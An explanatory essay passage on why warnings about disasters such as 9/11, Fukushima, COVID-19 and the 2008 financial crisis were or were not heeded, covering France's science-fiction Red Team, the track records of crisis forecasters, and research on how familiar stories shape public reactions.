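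Her findings complicate the idea that more warnings produce better preparation, because a vivid and well-founded account of one disaster can make it harder to think about a slightly different one. Officials had good reason to focus on influenza, which had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century and came with a detailed scenario that every department could plan around. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, had worried that people would mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. The familiar kind of hijacking had a similar effect on the FAA's analysts.

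### Excuse or explanation?

The main objection to the phrase is that it excuses people who had been warned. If nobody could imagine the disaster, nobody in particular was negligent. The House committee on Katrina chose "a failure of initiative" instead for this reason. The 9/11 Commission also had a political motive to prefer an explanation that singled no one out. Its members wanted a unanimous report on a period that covered one Democratic and one Republican administration, and they published it less than four months before a presidential election.

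The best reply is that a scenario in a file may have no influence on decisions. The 9/11 Commission thought both presidents had understood that al Qaeda was a danger, but that the threat "had not yet become compelling". United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth plane, shows how much people's actions can change once a threat is compelling. For decades airlines had taught crews to cooperate with hijackers, assuming the hijackers wanted to land and negotiate. The passengers on Flight 93 had no new equipment or powers, but they attacked the hijackers after learning by telephone that other planes had hit the World Trade Center.

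To tell whether "failure of imagination" is an explanation or an excuse, it helps to know who had the warning, how specific it was, and what acting on it would have required.

| Disaster | Who held the warning | How specific it was | What acting would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Analysts and officials scattered across several agencies | The method, but not the date, the flights or the scale | Little to retrain crews, more to strengthen cockpit doors, and possibly a war to remove al Qaeda from Afghanistan |
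| Apollo 1 | The crew and the programme's managers | Flammable material in the cabin, but not the danger of this test | Delay, a new hatch and safer materials |
| Fukushima | TEPCO's managers from 2008, the regulator fully only in March 2011 | The place and the height of the wave, from a disputed model | Tens of billions of yen for a sea wall, much less to protect pumps and backup power |
| COVID-19 in Britain | Scientists and the health department | The family of virus, but not the date or severity | A great deal to keep a large testing system ready, very little to write a plan for one |

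A failure of imagination is hardest to believe as an explanation for Fukushima, because the people who could have ordered protective work had a tsunami estimate for their own site. They may have had reasons to doubt the estimate, but they had thought of the possibility. In Britain, nobody had forecast COVID-19 itself. But officials wrongly believed they already had a coronavirus plan, and writing one would have cost very little, so a failure of imagination can't be the whole explanation there either.

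A failure of imagination may explain some decisions made before September 11 better than others. Officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable, and they might have thought differently if they had accurately pictured thousands of deaths. Warning flight crews that a hijacker might want to crash the plane would have taken little effort, and the FAA already had the idea in writing. The failure to warn them looks more like ordinary neglect.

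Sometimes neither verdict is right. Officials may be right to put other priorities ahead of a vague warning that would be very expensive to act on, even if the disaster then happens. The three questions are also much easier to answer after a disaster. Asking them of every threat reported in 2001 would have required an enormous staff.

### Asking writers for help

In October 2001 the US Army asked Hollywood screenwriters and directors to think up possible terrorist attacks. The Institute for Creative Technologies, an Army-funded centre at the University of Southern California, brought the group together. It included Steven de Souza, who co-wrote *Die Hard*. The Army did not publish the scenarios, and there is no public evidence that they changed its plans or stopped an attack.

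The French defence ministry began a longer attempt in 2019, when it created the Red Team Défense to invent threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. The group consists of about ten science-fiction writers and artists without military experience. The ministry wants ideas soldiers would not have had, according to The Connexion's *French sci-fi writers imagine future wars so the army can prepare*. A "blue team" of ministry staff works with the writers, and a "purple team" supplies technical expertise.

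The first scenario was about a nation of pirates. *Why The World's Military Leaders Are Drafting Science Fiction Writers* (Worldcrunch) describes another, in which cities in 2056 shelter behind shields against missiles that travel at six times the speed of sound. PSL, the Paris university that works with the ministry on the project, summarises a third, in which failed genetic engineering turns nature into deadly "green zones" across the battlefield. *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (Fayet and Ferey, 2023) discusses the project alongside war games, as a way to get past bureaucratic habits and find blind spots in French defence policy.

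The evidence that the project works is weak. The ministry says it has already made changes because of the writers, but it is judging its own project. Outsiders can't check much of the work. Emmanuel Chiva, who ran the agency in charge, said in 2021 that all of that year's topics were classified. In Defense News' *French sci-fi writers set out to scare the military establishment* (2021), he explained that France did not want to "give ideas to our opponents". A researcher writing for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was struck by the complete absence of critical debate about the project and worried about its effect on relations between the armed forces and civilians. *The French army's Red Team program*, an academic article, questions whether an organisation that values efficiency should base strategy on a genre with such a paradoxical view of the future.

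Armies may also have enough scenarios already. NORAD's planners had thought of an airliner hitting the Pentagon without a novelist's help, and had rejected the idea. Hallett also recommends red teams, but hers would do a different job from the French one. People from outside the civil service would challenge the evidence and advice behind existing plans. Such a team might have asked why planners assumed the next coronavirus would kill only 200 people.

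Writers may be more useful for making a known danger hard to ignore. Clarke credited Clancy with that, and Matt Hancock credited *Contagion* with something similar over vaccines. Both men were talking about popular entertainment, which no government had commissioned or kept secret.

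## Did the people who warned of the 2008 financial crisis gain influence afterwards?

On 14 March 2008, the Federal Reserve intervened to keep the investment bank Bear Stearns from failing. The same day Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary then at Citigroup, told a Washington audience that "few, if any people" had anticipated such a meltdown in the credit markets. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) quotes the heads of the Australian and Dutch central banks making similar claims over the following year.

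Several people who warned of the 2008 financial crisis became famous afterwards, and one went on to run a central bank, but few had much say in how governments responded to the crisis. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, they could say "I told you so", as some AI researchers did in July 2026.

### Who warned, and of what

Brooksley Born gave the earliest of the well-known warnings. She chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small federal agency. In May 1998 the CFTC asked whether it should regulate over-the-counter derivatives, which are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Born worried that no regulator could see how much the parties owed one another. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange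 Commission announced their "grave concerns" the same day, arguing that her inquiry could cast doubt on the legal status of existing contracts.

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed in September 1998, and the New York branch of the Federal Reserve arranged for the fund's creditors to rescue it. Congress still barred Born from issuing rules for six months. She left in 1999, and a law passed the next year exempted most of these derivatives from regulation. Born had identified a weakness in the financial system but had not forecast a housing crash.

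Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave his warning in August 2005 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's yearly conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. According to the bank's *Foreword* (2005), the meeting was partly meant to honour Greenspan, who was about to retire. In *The Greenspan Era*, Rajan (2005) argued that new ways of paying people in finance had made the financial system more dangerous.

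Rajan explained that bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s earned a largely fixed salary and had little reason to gamble. By 2005, investment managers earned much more when returns were high and lost only a little when they were low. They could therefore gain by taking "tail" risks, which pay well most of the time but very occasionally cause a disaster. In his example, a manager sells guarantees against a borrower's default, collects the fees, and appears to beat competitors without taking extra risk, until the borrower defaults. Managers also copied one another, because they were unlikely to be fired for losing money when everyone else did. Banks were selling many of their loans but keeping the riskiest portions, so they might be short of cash in a panic, just when other firms needed to borrow from them.

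Rajan concluded that these developments might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He suggested that top investment managers put perhaps 10 per cent of their pay into the assets they managed and leave it there until a year after they quit. Three years later the government had to rescue AIG, an insurer that had sold guarantees on mortgage securities in much the way he described.

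The response at Jackson Hole was mostly hostile. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn (2005) defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which relied heavily on private interest and new technology to make finance work well. Lawrence Summers, who had followed Rubin as Treasury secretary, compared modern finance to transport, where people had gone from walking to relying on vehicles that others own. In the discussion published by the Kansas City Fed (2005), he called Rajan's "slightly Luddite premise" largely misguided.

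In the summer of 2005, Nouriel Roubini of New York University predicted that American house prices, adjusted for inflation, would fall by at least 30 per cent in three years. Prices kept rising for about another year, then fell until 2012. In August 2006 he wrote that the housing slump alone could cause a recession, and he repeated the warning in a talk at the IMF that September. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) quotes an economist who heard the talk: "He sounded like a madman in 2006."

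Robert Shiller of Yale was more cautious. In 2005 he wrote that a worldwide recession was not inevitable but a much more serious risk than most people acknowledged.

The investors portrayed in Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* (2010) and its 2015 film adaptation mostly shared their views only with their clients. In 2005 Michael Burry, a doctor turned fund manager, started buying contracts that would pay out if mortgage bonds failed. Steve Eisman and the founders of a small fund called Cornwall Capital made similar bets. These contracts were a kind of derivative that the 2000 law had left unregulated. The investors had good reason to keep quiet while they were still buying. Their trades don't count as prior warnings in the sense used here, because the public didn't know about them.

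### Bezemer's test

After the crash, journalists and investors looked for people who had predicted it. A public-radio reporter, writing for WBAA (2012), recalled a gloomy interview with the economist Richard Wolff shortly before Lehman failed. The reporter hadn't asked other economists about Wolff's views because Wolff was a Marxist.

Bezemer wanted to separate people who had understood the danger from those who had guessed. With enough commentators, he pointed out, somebody will have predicted almost anything. He therefore included only analysts who met four conditions:

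- They explained how they had reached their conclusion.
- They linked a fall in property prices to a recession in the wider economy.
- They made the prediction themselves, in public.
- They gave some indication of when it would happen.

Twelve people passed the test, including Roubini, Shiller, the stockbroker Peter Schiff, Dean Baker of a Washington think tank and the Australian economist Steve Keen. Rajan failed because he had not said when trouble might come. But a regulator could have acted on his speech without knowing the date, and could not have worked out which rule to change from a forecast of "a recession by 2008".

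Bezemer also looked for a shared theory, assuming that lucky guessers would have little theory in common. He found that his twelve all paid attention to debt and to the balance sheets of households and firms, which the standard forecasting models mostly ignored. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that they were just lucky. But people who share a theory that emphasizes debt will worry at the same time, whether or not a crisis is near. Wynne Godley, whose models Bezemer admired, had co-written an article in 2000 warning that American prosperity was doomed, and in 2001 the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer predicted that the housing bubble would lead to a deep recession. A list of people who turned out to be right can't show how often the same theory had raised false alarms.

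Some entries on the list now look weaker than they did in June 2009. In 2006 Keen wrote that Australia would be in recession long before it reduced its debts, and might already be in one. When Bezemer was writing, official forecasters expected the Australian economy to shrink in 2009. It grew instead, and Australia had no recession by the usual definition until 2020. Baker's forecast for the United States was close. He expected the economy to shrink by 0.7 per cent in 2007, and although it grew by about 2 per cent, the recession began that December. He sold his flat in May 2004, about eighteen months before prices in his neighbourhood peaked.

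### "This financial crisis was avoidable"

In 2009 Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) to find out what had caused the crash. In its January 2011 report, the FCIC rejected Rubin's position and concluded that "this financial crisis was avoidable." It said that bankers and regulators had ignored plain warning signs, including the growth of risky mortgage lending, reports of abuses by lenders and the rapid spread of unregulated derivatives.

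The six members appointed by Democrats supported the finding and the four appointed by Republicans dissented, whereas the 9/11 Commission had been unanimous. Three of the dissenters pointed out that countries with different regulations had also had housing bubbles, and blamed a worldwide glut of credit along with several other causes. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed the American government for pushing lenders to make bad housing loans. Born was in the majority, so she was helping to judge officials who had overruled her.

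A warning doesn't make a disaster avoidable unless somebody had good reason to believe it and the means to act. The FCIC's best evidence that the crisis was avoidable was therefore the Federal Reserve's failure to act on known lending abuses, rather than the predictions of a crash. The Federal Reserve had held the legal power to ban abusive mortgage lending since 1994 but hardly used it before 2008. Consumer groups had been complaining about the loans for years, and no one needed to forecast a recession to see that lenders should check whether borrowers could repay.

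### Fame and power after 2008

| Person | Recognition | Later positions | Related changes in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born | Profile in Courage Award and a television documentary, both 2009 | Member of the FCIC | A 2010 law brought most of the derivatives she had asked about under regulation |
| Rajan | A leading business-book prize in 2010 for *Fault Lines* | Chief economic adviser to India's government, then governor of its central bank, 2013–16 | The European Union made banks delay part of their bonuses; by 2024 US regulators had still not finished pay rules that Congress ordered in 2010 |
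| Roubini | Worldwide press coverage as "Dr. Doom" | Professor and consultant | No clear effect |
| Shiller | Nobel prize in economics, 2013 | Professor at Yale | No clear effect |
| Burry | A best-selling book and a successful film | Fund manager | No clear effect |
| Schiff | Frequent television appearances | Lost a Republican Senate primary in 2010 | No clear effect |

The most famous people in this group had little visible effect on the law. Born's cause fared best, because the 2010 Dodd–Frank Act gave the CFTC much of the authority she had wanted. But by then AIG had needed a rescue that grew to more than $180 billion in commitments, and Congress would probably have regulated derivatives even if nobody had remembered her. Gary Gensler, the CFTC chairman who wrote most of the new rules, had worked at the Treasury under Summers and supported the 2000 law that exempted these contracts.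 He later said he should have done more to protect the public.

Rajan is the only one who gained high office. Being proved right may have helped, but he had been the IMF's chief economist before he was credited with predicting the crisis, and he was already leading a review of India's financial system in 2007. At the Reserve Bank of India he had to deal with high inflation and bad loans, rather than the American bankers' pay he had warned about.

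Being wrong did little harm to the careers of Rajan's critics. Summers became President Obama's chief economic adviser in January 2009, and Kohn stayed at the Federal Reserve until 2010 before joining the Bank of England's new committee on financial stability. Governments needed people who knew how to run a rescue, and most of those people had held senior posts during the boom. Summers's record may have hurt him later. In 2013 he was a leading candidate to chair the Federal Reserve, but he withdrew after several Democratic senators opposed him, partly because of his past support for deregulation.

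### Why one correct call is weak evidence

There may have been good reasons not to give the famous forecasters more power. Imagine 100 forecasters who say each year whether a crisis is coming, in a country that has one crisis every 20 years. Ten are pessimists who always say yes. The other 90 are careful. Each of them has a one-in-ten chance of predicting a real crisis and gives a false alarm in one out of every 100 quiet years.

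All ten pessimists predict the crisis, and so do about nine of the careful forecasters. Pessimists therefore make up more than half of those who get it right, though they are only a tenth of the profession. Over the 20 years, each pessimist is wrong 19 times, while a careful forecaster is wrong about once, usually by missing the crisis. A careful forecaster's warning has about a one-in-three chance of being right, compared with one in twenty for a pessimist's. The only way to tell the two groups apart is to look at what they said in the years without a crisis.

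Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, made this argument with a formal model and tested it in two laboratory experiments and on professional forecasts. The forecasts came from a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which about 50 economists regularly predicted measures such as growth and inflation. Denrell and Fang used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 per cent above or below the average forecast. Economists who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes were less accurate overall.

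The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for everyone else, according to *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview published as Denrell (2013). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, topped the survey for 2005 after correctly predicting high inflation. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

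Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who overreact to a single sign predict them more often than people who weigh all the evidence. Fang warned in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that prizes for forecaster of the year could go to "a procession of cranks".

Judging forecasters only after a disaster can make even an excellent one look bad. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to that forecast every time. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51 and the good forecaster's was 0.64. When they scored only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) proposes grouping forecasts by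 what people predicted rather than by what happened. For example, one would take every forecast that gave a 30 per cent chance of a crisis and check whether a crisis followed about 30 per cent of the time.

Denrell and Fang's survey data covered three fairly calm years and no financial crisis, so they can't show that any particular person was lucky about 2008. In the imaginary country above, nine of the nineteen people who called the crisis were good forecasters. Denrell goes further, saying that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to reflect luck than skill. That seems too strong for Shiller, who identified both the stock-market bubble of the late 1990s and the housing bubble, and explained each time why he thought prices were too high. The finding also applies less to Born and Rajan, because they described how a crisis could happen, and anyone could check their reasoning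 against contracts and pay packages that already existed.

### What the prophets said next

Roubini's later record fits Denrell and Fang's account quite well. Keohane lists three failed predictions that Roubini made within six months of Lehman's collapse. In October 2008 he expected governments to close the financial markets for a week or two, but they didn't. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. That March he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600, but it finished the year above 1,115. In 2022 he forecast a long and severe American recession, but the economy grew in 2023.

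Roubini was not always gloomy. At a 2014 conference, sitting next to Schiff, he told the audience to call him "Dr. Boom", according to Fortune (2014). During a market panic in August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he saw little sign of a hard landing for the American economy, and he was right. The article still introduced him as Dr. Doom. CFA Institute's *Nouriel Roubini* (2019) told investment professionals that he was "well worth a listen", citing his call on housing. Roubini's website lists crises he says he foresaw, going back to Europe's currency troubles in the early 1990s.

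Other forecasters who were right about the crisis also made wrong predictions. By 2010, Keen had lost a bet on Australian house prices. Schiff spent years warning that the Federal Reserve's rescue would cause ruinous inflation, but prices rose slowly for the next decade. Burry posted "Sell" at the end of January 2023 and admitted two months later that he had been wrong.

### Did people believe the next warning?

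Investors seemed to take some later warnings more seriously because of 2008. The bank analyst Meredith Whitney had become famous for predicting in 2007 that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend. In December 2010 she said on television that 50 to 100 or more American cities and counties might fail to repay their debts within a year, with losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. The *New York Times* called her "a seer on banks" in a headline listed by Lerch and colleagues. Investors had already begun to leave municipal bond funds, and they withdrew billions of dollars more in the following weeks. Actual defaults came nowhere near what she had predicted.

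Eisman did better with his next warning. In 2010 he told a Senate committee that for-profit colleges resembled the mortgage lenders he had bet against, because they profited from government-backed loans whether or not students could repay them. The government was already preparing rules for these colleges, so his testimony didn't start that process. Critics fairly objected that he was betting against the colleges' shares and would gain if senators believed him, but two of the largest chains collapsed within six years.

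These warnings came from individual celebrities. There is little evidence on whether the wider public became more willing to believe economists who warned of a crisis. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a lot of confidence in banks fell from 41 per cent in 2007 to 22 per cent in 2009, but people who stopped trusting bankers may not trust economists either.

Governments did make warning more routine. Dodd–Frank created a council of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system and an office to collect data for it. The IMF began running early-warning exercises. In the Levy Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, Bezemer repeated his hope that policymakers would adopt the balance-sheet models used by the forecasters he had studied. The Bank of England published one in 2016, but such models did not replace the standard ones.

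### Whose explanation won?

The people who warned of the 2008 crisis supported conflicting policies, so the crisis couldn't vindicate all of them. Born wanted more regulation of derivatives, and Rajan wanted to change how financiers were paid. Baker wanted officials to deal with the housing bubble before it grew. Schiff and Richebächer blamed the Federal Reserve for keeping interest rates too low, and Schiff thought the government should have let failing banks go under. Politicians could find support for almost any response from someone who had predicted the crash.

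Democrats controlled both houses of Congress when it passed Dodd–Frank in July 2010, so the law mostly followed the explanation that blamed deregulation and reckless banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported six months later, too late for its finding that the crisis was avoidable to affect the law. The public drew opposing lessons. The Tea Party movement of 2009 was angry about bailouts and government debt, and the Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 about banks and inequality. *The Big Short* brought the story that blamed banks to a large audience, with bankers as villains and a few clever outsiders as heroes.

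Congress loosened the 2010 law in 2018, raising the size at which a bank automatically faced the toughest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. In 2022 Rajan returned to Jackson Hole with a paper in which he and three colleagues argued that banks had come to depend on money the Federal Reserve had created and could run short of cash as it withdrew that money. Nobody called him a Luddite this time, but the Federal Reserve continued to withdraw the money. In March 2023 depositors tried to take $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and it failed. The bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold. Its main problem was heavy losses on long-term bonds as interest rates rose, which Rajan's paper had not focused on. In a review the following month, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, and then its own supervisors, who had seen weaknesses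 but been slow to act on them.

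## Why might a familiar story amplify a disaster, and why might it dull the reaction?

Raghuram Rajan's audience at Jackson Hole dismissed his warning about banks, which turned out to be right. Reporters at Three Mile Island went to see a thriller to find out what might be happening inside the reactor. Psychologists and political scientists have several explanations for why an earlier account might strengthen or weaken people's reactions to a disaster. Most of the experiments behind these explanations were not about real disasters.

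### Ease of imagining

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it or recall examples, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 presidential election by asking 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory. Earlier researchers had thought people might come to expect an event by working out its causes, but asking some of the students to explain the result they had imagined made no further difference.

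His other experiment had a more mixed result. Ninety-three students each imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record.

*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 study) describes similar experiments outside politics and sport. People who imagined being arrested came to think they were more likely to be arrested, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later. Sherman and his colleagues then tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine by telling students about an invented disease. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture,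 such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the obscure ones made them think it less likely.

A film can therefore make a danger seem more likely by making it easier to picture. Most people can already picture water pouring over a levee, but the contracts that nearly ruined AIG are much harder to picture. Someone who tried and failed to picture them before 2008 might even have felt reassured. *The Big Short* made them easier to picture, but it came out after the crash.

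Imagining can also make people's judgements more accurate. *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, from MCAB Lab, a psychology laboratory at Duke University, cites a 2021 study in which people judged pandemic risks better after combining facts with imagined consequences. A film usually supplies the consequences without the facts. All these experiments measured what people expected or did after imagining something, and none tested how people react when the imagined event happens.

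### A frame that is already there

John Kingdon, who introduced the term "focusing event", thought a disaster seldom puts a problem on the government's agenda by itself. Birkland (2019) summarises this in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* as the view that such events "need an accompaniment". For Kingdon, this could be an existing perception of a problem, which the event then reinforces. He argued this most clearly about symbols such as the CAT scanner, an expensive X-ray machine that came to symbolise rising medical costs because people were already uneasy about them. A phrase such as "China Syndrome" may work in the same way, by naming a worry that people already have.

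A familiar story gives people a way to define the problem as soon as a disaster happens, and DeLeo and colleagues explain that a particular definition narrows the range of possible solutions. Advocates then argue that the disaster would not have happened, or would have done less harm, if the government had adopted their policy. They have to work fast, because Birkland describes how opponents try to slow the discussion until the alarm has faded and the costs of acting are clearer. A familiar story presumably helps the advocates because they spend less time explaining the problem.

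By 2019, Birkland no longer thought that a focusing event made the real problem clearer. He argued that large events become symbols, and that different groups can give them whatever meaning suits their aims. A ready-made explanation can also be wrong, as it was in New Orleans when people assumed that the storm had been too big for the floodwalls.

### Signal value and social amplification

Paul Slovic's article *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987, offers a way to predict which accidents will seem ominous. When people rate hazards, their answers vary mainly along two dimensions. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The other is how unknown the hazard is, which is high for new dangers that people can't see and scientists don't fully understand. Accidents involving hazards that score high on both tend to seem the most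 ominous. Kasperson and colleagues point out that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little public concern, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause a great deal.

Fiction could affect these two dimensions in opposite ways. A film about a meltdown makes reactors more frightening but also more familiar. The effect on familiarity is probably weaker, because seeing a control room on screen gives a viewer little reason to think that engineers understand reactors any better.

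Many of the messages that Kasperson and colleagues associate with high signal value concern the people in charge. If waste leaks from a storage site, the public may conclude that the managers have lost control of it. If a regulator resigns for reasons of conscience, they may conclude that somebody is hiding something. Films about cover-ups have led viewers to these conclusions many times, so viewers may need less evidence to reach them about a real incident.

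Kasperson and colleagues also describe how a reaction grows as news travels. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends each select part of what they hear, interpret it and pass it on. They attach values and symbols to it, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy, and people check their interpretations with one another before deciding whether to act. The consequences can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, its French competitors were pleased at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

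Stories would mostly act as symbols in this process, and Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing symbols is the most powerful way to change how strongly people react to a message. They offered their account as a framework for research rather than a tested theory. They also use "amplification" more broadly, for any reaction stronger than technical experts would expect. Such a reaction can happen without fiction influencing it, so a large public response to a small accident doesn't show that a film contributed to it.

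### How familiarity can weaken the reaction

People learn little from an event they already expected. They may also stop noticing a type of accident because it happens so often, which helps explain why Americans hear little about most train derailments.

A familiar story might dull the reaction to a disaster by making people doubt their own fears. In an experiment with 28 students, *The availability heuristic revisited* found that people gave the lowest estimates of how often something happened when they believed an irrelevant feature of the setting had made examples easier to recall, and the highest when they believed it had made recall harder. Someone who notices that their picture of an epidemic comes from *Contagion* might similarly lower their estimate of the danger, perhaps too much. This is only a plausible extension, because the experiment was very small and did not involve films.

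Vivid details can also distract. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, argue that such details help people take in a message if they fit its theme and can make it harder to take in if they don't. A picture of a burning city might suit an article about a hurricane but not one about bankers' bonuses, even if both articles are meant to warn of a catastrophe.

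A real event can also look small beside a fictional one. In *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad (2002) told participants in four experiments how common invented diseases were in two groups, such as women and men. Participants judged women's vulnerability against the rate among men, so the same rate among women seemed less worrying if the disease was more common among men. If people use films as a standard in this way, an accident that kills nobody may seem trivial after a film in which millions die. But the experiments compared two groups of supposedly real patients, and people may not judge real events against a story they know is invented.

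Finally, people may think the source is exaggerating. Kasperson and colleagues write that people are likely to believe an independent scientist and to doubt a nuclear company's press release. Earlier false alarms may add to the suspicion, although researchers disagree about how much. But open disagreement about whether a source is exaggerating may not calm people who already fear the danger. Kasperson and colleagues expect public disputes between experts to increase these people's concern by making it seem that nobody really understands the danger.

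### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a belief, can show how these effects combine. Suppose a listener thinks a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of being seriously dangerous, and then hears a report of an alarming incident. She thinks such a report is 80 per cent likely if the danger is real and 10 per cent likely if it isn't, since harmless technologies sometimes have alarming accidents.

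Out of 1,000 technologies like this one, she would expect 100 to be dangerous and 80 of those to produce an alarming report. Of the 900 harmless ones, 90 would also produce a report. Dangerous technologies would therefore account for 80 of the 170 reports, so after hearing the report she should put the chance of danger at about 47 per cent.

Now suppose she thinks hype would produce the same report half the time even without any danger. The 900 harmless technologies would then produce 450 reports instead of 90, and the chance of danger would fall to 80 out of 530, or about 15 per cent.

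| Listener | Belief before the report | Chance of the report if there is no danger | Calculation | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has hardly heard of the danger | 1% | 10% | 8 ÷ (8 + 99) | 7% |
| Takes it somewhat seriously | 10% | 10% | 80 ÷ (80 + 90) | 47% |
| Takes it somewhat seriously but suspects hype | 10% | 50% | 80 ÷ (80 + 450) | 15% |
| Is already convinced | 90% | 10% | 720 ÷ (720 + 10) | 99% |

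The convinced listener can move by only nine points, because their belief is already close to 100 per cent. The listener who has hardly heard of the danger doesn't move far either. With these numbers, the report has the largest effect on somebody who starts at about 26 per cent and ends at about 74. Stories and warnings can therefore prepare people for a strong reaction by making them take a danger somewhat seriously without convincing them.

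The comparison between the first and third listeners is less obvious. Suppose years of stories and warnings have raised somebody's belief from 1 to 10 per cent but also made her suspect hype. The report raises her belief by about five points, to 15 per cent. Without the stories, it would have raised it by more than six points, to about 7 per cent. In a survey that measured only the change in her opinion, the stories would seem to have dulled her reaction, although they left her twice as worried.

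Expecting a real danger to look as it does in a film can also stop a listener from changing her mind. If she thinks a real danger would cause a catastrophe, she may give a minor incident only a 10 per cent chance of happening even if the danger is real. She gives it the same chance if there is no danger, so the incident is not evidence either way, and her estimate of the probability that the danger is real stays at 10 per cent.

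People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Imagining Carter's victory changed the predictions of Carroll's students, even though it gave them no information about the voters. People may also count the same evidence several times. If ten newspapers repeat one company's statement, that is still only one report, but Kasperson and colleagues note that hearing a claim from several sources tends to make people believe it more.

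### Attention, belief and demands for action

The calculation is only about belief. People can believe in a danger without giving it much attention, as Kasperson and colleagues found with smoking and with driving without a seat belt. They can also follow a disaster closely without changing their minds. Vivid pictures and suspense mostly affect attention, while suspicion of hype mostly affects belief. That suspicion may also attract attention, since an argument about whether a company is exaggerating is news.

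A disaster can get a lot of attention without being a surprise. COVID-19 spread over weeks, and experts had long expected a pandemic, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it profoundly affected what Congress discussed and the *New York Times* covered. In early 2021, they did not yet see the kind of learning that would help with similar hazards. They also caution that a new law isn't proof of learning, because legislators often just give more money to existing programmes.

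To demand a particular action, people also need someone to hold responsible and a remedy that seems workable, and a familiar frame can supply both. Even so, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains Kingdon's theory that attention to a problem has to coincide with a practical proposal and favourable politics. These usually come together only briefly.

The convinced listener in the table matters more to politics than readers might guess from her nine points. She may have wanted new rules for years, and the disaster gives her a chance to get them. If she belongs to a campaign group, she can organise other people while they are paying attention. So a disaster can greatly increase political activity among people whose beliefs it hardly changed, and a survey of beliefs would not measure that increase.

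### What differed between the disasters

Earlier beliefs matter most when an event is ambiguous. In the example, if the event could not have happened without the danger, every listener ends up 100 per cent sure the danger is real, whether she started at 1 per cent or 90. Similarly, the September 11 attacks convinced people that al Qaeda could kill thousands of Americans, whether or not they had read a novel or an intelligence report that warned of it. The earlier warnings could still affect whom people blamed.

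Three Mile Island was much more ambiguous, because it did little visible harm. People interpreted it according to what they already thought about reactors, and by 1979 many were worried but not convinced, unlike the public at the time of the Fermi accident. The industry's earlier reassurances made the accident more informative, since people who had believed them would not have expected one. People also could not plausibly dismiss the accident as hype, because the company was trying to play it down. Earlier stories could likewise strongly affect how people interpret an AI warning shot, but much would depend on whether they thought the AI company gained from the alarm.

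In January 2020, the reports from Wuhan were ambiguous, and people who thought health agencies had exaggerated the 2009 influenza pandemic had some reason to discount the new warnings. By April, when New York's hospitals were full, that doubt was much harder to maintain.

Before 2008, people had a similar reason to doubt gloomy economists, because some economists predict a crash every year. Lehman's failure showed that there was a crisis but not what had caused it. A crash was about equally likely whether banks had been reckless or the Federal Reserve had kept interest rates too low, so it gave people little reason to prefer either explanation, and they mostly kept the one they already favoured.

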